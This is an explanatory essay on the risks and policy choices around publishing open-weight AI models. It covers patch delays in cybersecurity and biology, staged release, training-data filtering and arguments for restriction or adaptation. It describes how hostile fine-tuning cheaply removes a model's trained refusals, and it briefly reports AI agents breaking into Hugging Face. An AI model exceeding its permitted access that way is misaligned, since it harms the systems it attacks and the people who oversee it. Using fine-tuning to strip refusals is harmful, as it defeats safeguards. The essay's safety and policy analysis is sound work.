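Finding bugs faster can help defenders but also give attackers new opportunities, because each published fix points to a flaw in software people are still using. Ament and colleagues advise maintainers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and then release them quickly. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but the fastest successful attack took only 12 hours.

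### Why biology needs a longer delay

Biological defences are rarely ready within six months. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed in record time, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. Stocks of protective equipment, better ventilation and systems for spotting new outbreaks take years to build. The closest equivalent to a software patch is a better check on orders for synthetic DNA. Suppliers could introduce one in months, but it would not stop someone who already had the material.

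Nobody has measured the lag in biology as carefully as AISI has in hacking, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. There is some evidence that safeguards differ, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American comparison models.

Delaying a model's release by a given time therefore protects less against biological misuse than against hacking, even though the worst biological outcome could be far more serious. A developer might reasonably publish a model with strong hacking skills once defenders have had it for several months. The same schedule would make little sense for a model that could guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, because the defences would still be years away. Not everyone with such a model could make a pathogen, since they would also need laboratory skills and materials, but the developer could not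 recall the model after publishing it.

### Making open weights safer

Developers can release a model in stages. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed the weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access first, as Axios reports. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. A single serious bug from Glasswing takes about two weeks to patch on average, so the partners could not have fixed much in that time. A longer delay would help more, but it could let a competitor publish first.

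Another method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They still resisted hostile fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas trained refusals usually fail after a few dozen steps.

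That is a large improvement, but the attack in the test was cheap. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs roughly $30 at the prices used earlier. The same fine-tuning would cost about $450 for a model with 100 billion parameters. An organisation could afford far more, although it would also have to gather suitable text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information from a user's prompt or a search tool, and a larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge.

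Filtering training data is less promising against hacking than against biological misuse. A developer can leave out papers on enhancing viruses without making a model worse at writing software or answering legal questions. But hacking depends on understanding programs, so removing everything useful to hackers would also make the model a poor programmer.

AISI writes that no current approach guarantees safety but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. Testing a model before publication is probably the most important of these, because it is the developer's last chance to decide against publishing.

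### Restrict, adapt or publish?

Supporters of restriction point out that a company can publish a closed model later but can't withdraw one it has already published. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and argues that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

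This is persuasive about the risk but leaves open who would impose the restrictions. The strongest open-weight models in these tests come from Chinese companies, and an American law on publication would not apply to them. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not so far cover open models, even those from American developers.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They reported that companies including Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted the models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise, and warned that removing them later would take years. The chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. These measures would reduce dependence on China, but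 hackers could still use the models they had downloaded, and better American open models would give them another option.

Supporters of adaptation think governments should plan for the spread of these capabilities. Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. That would mean putting less effort into export bans and more into securing government and private systems. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that as computing gets cheaper, stopping the spread of a capability would require ever more intrusive control over ordinary people's computers. Toner instead favors preparing during the "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first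 appearance and its wide availability.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, attackers may also be slow to use a new model, which would give defenders extra time after its release. But defenders such as hospitals are also slow to change, usually slower than criminal gangs.

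Restricting access provides the delay that adaptation needs, so the two camps disagree less about the next six months than about what comes afterwards. It also goes too far to call the public release of similar models inevitable. Only a few companies publish models near the frontier, they choose whether to release each one, and Z.ai's two-week pause shows that such companies can be persuaded that some capabilities need care. A government that relied on their restraint would still take a large risk, since a single company could end the delay for everyone by releasing its model.

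Defenders of openness object that restricting access also harms people. Z.ai argues, according to Baptista and Chen, that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated. The case is also only one example, involving a company with unusually skilled staff.

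Other benefits are easier to establish. AISI stresses the risks, but it also lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and safety research that requires access to the weights as benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone. Competition lowers prices, as the gap between $85 and $46 for the same number of tokens suggests. Users can rely on a downloaded model to stay the same, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight in June because of a government order. For a business outside the United States, this reliability may be the best reason to keep a copy of the weights.

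The arguments for publishing downloadable models are strongest when the models' dangerous abilities are already common, because publishing another one gives attackers little new help. They are weaker for the first model to offer a dangerous ability, and weakest in biology, where few people who benefit from private hosting or low prices need help with pathogens. A developer could often keep most of the benefits of publishing by releasing a filtered model, or by waiting until defenders have caught up.
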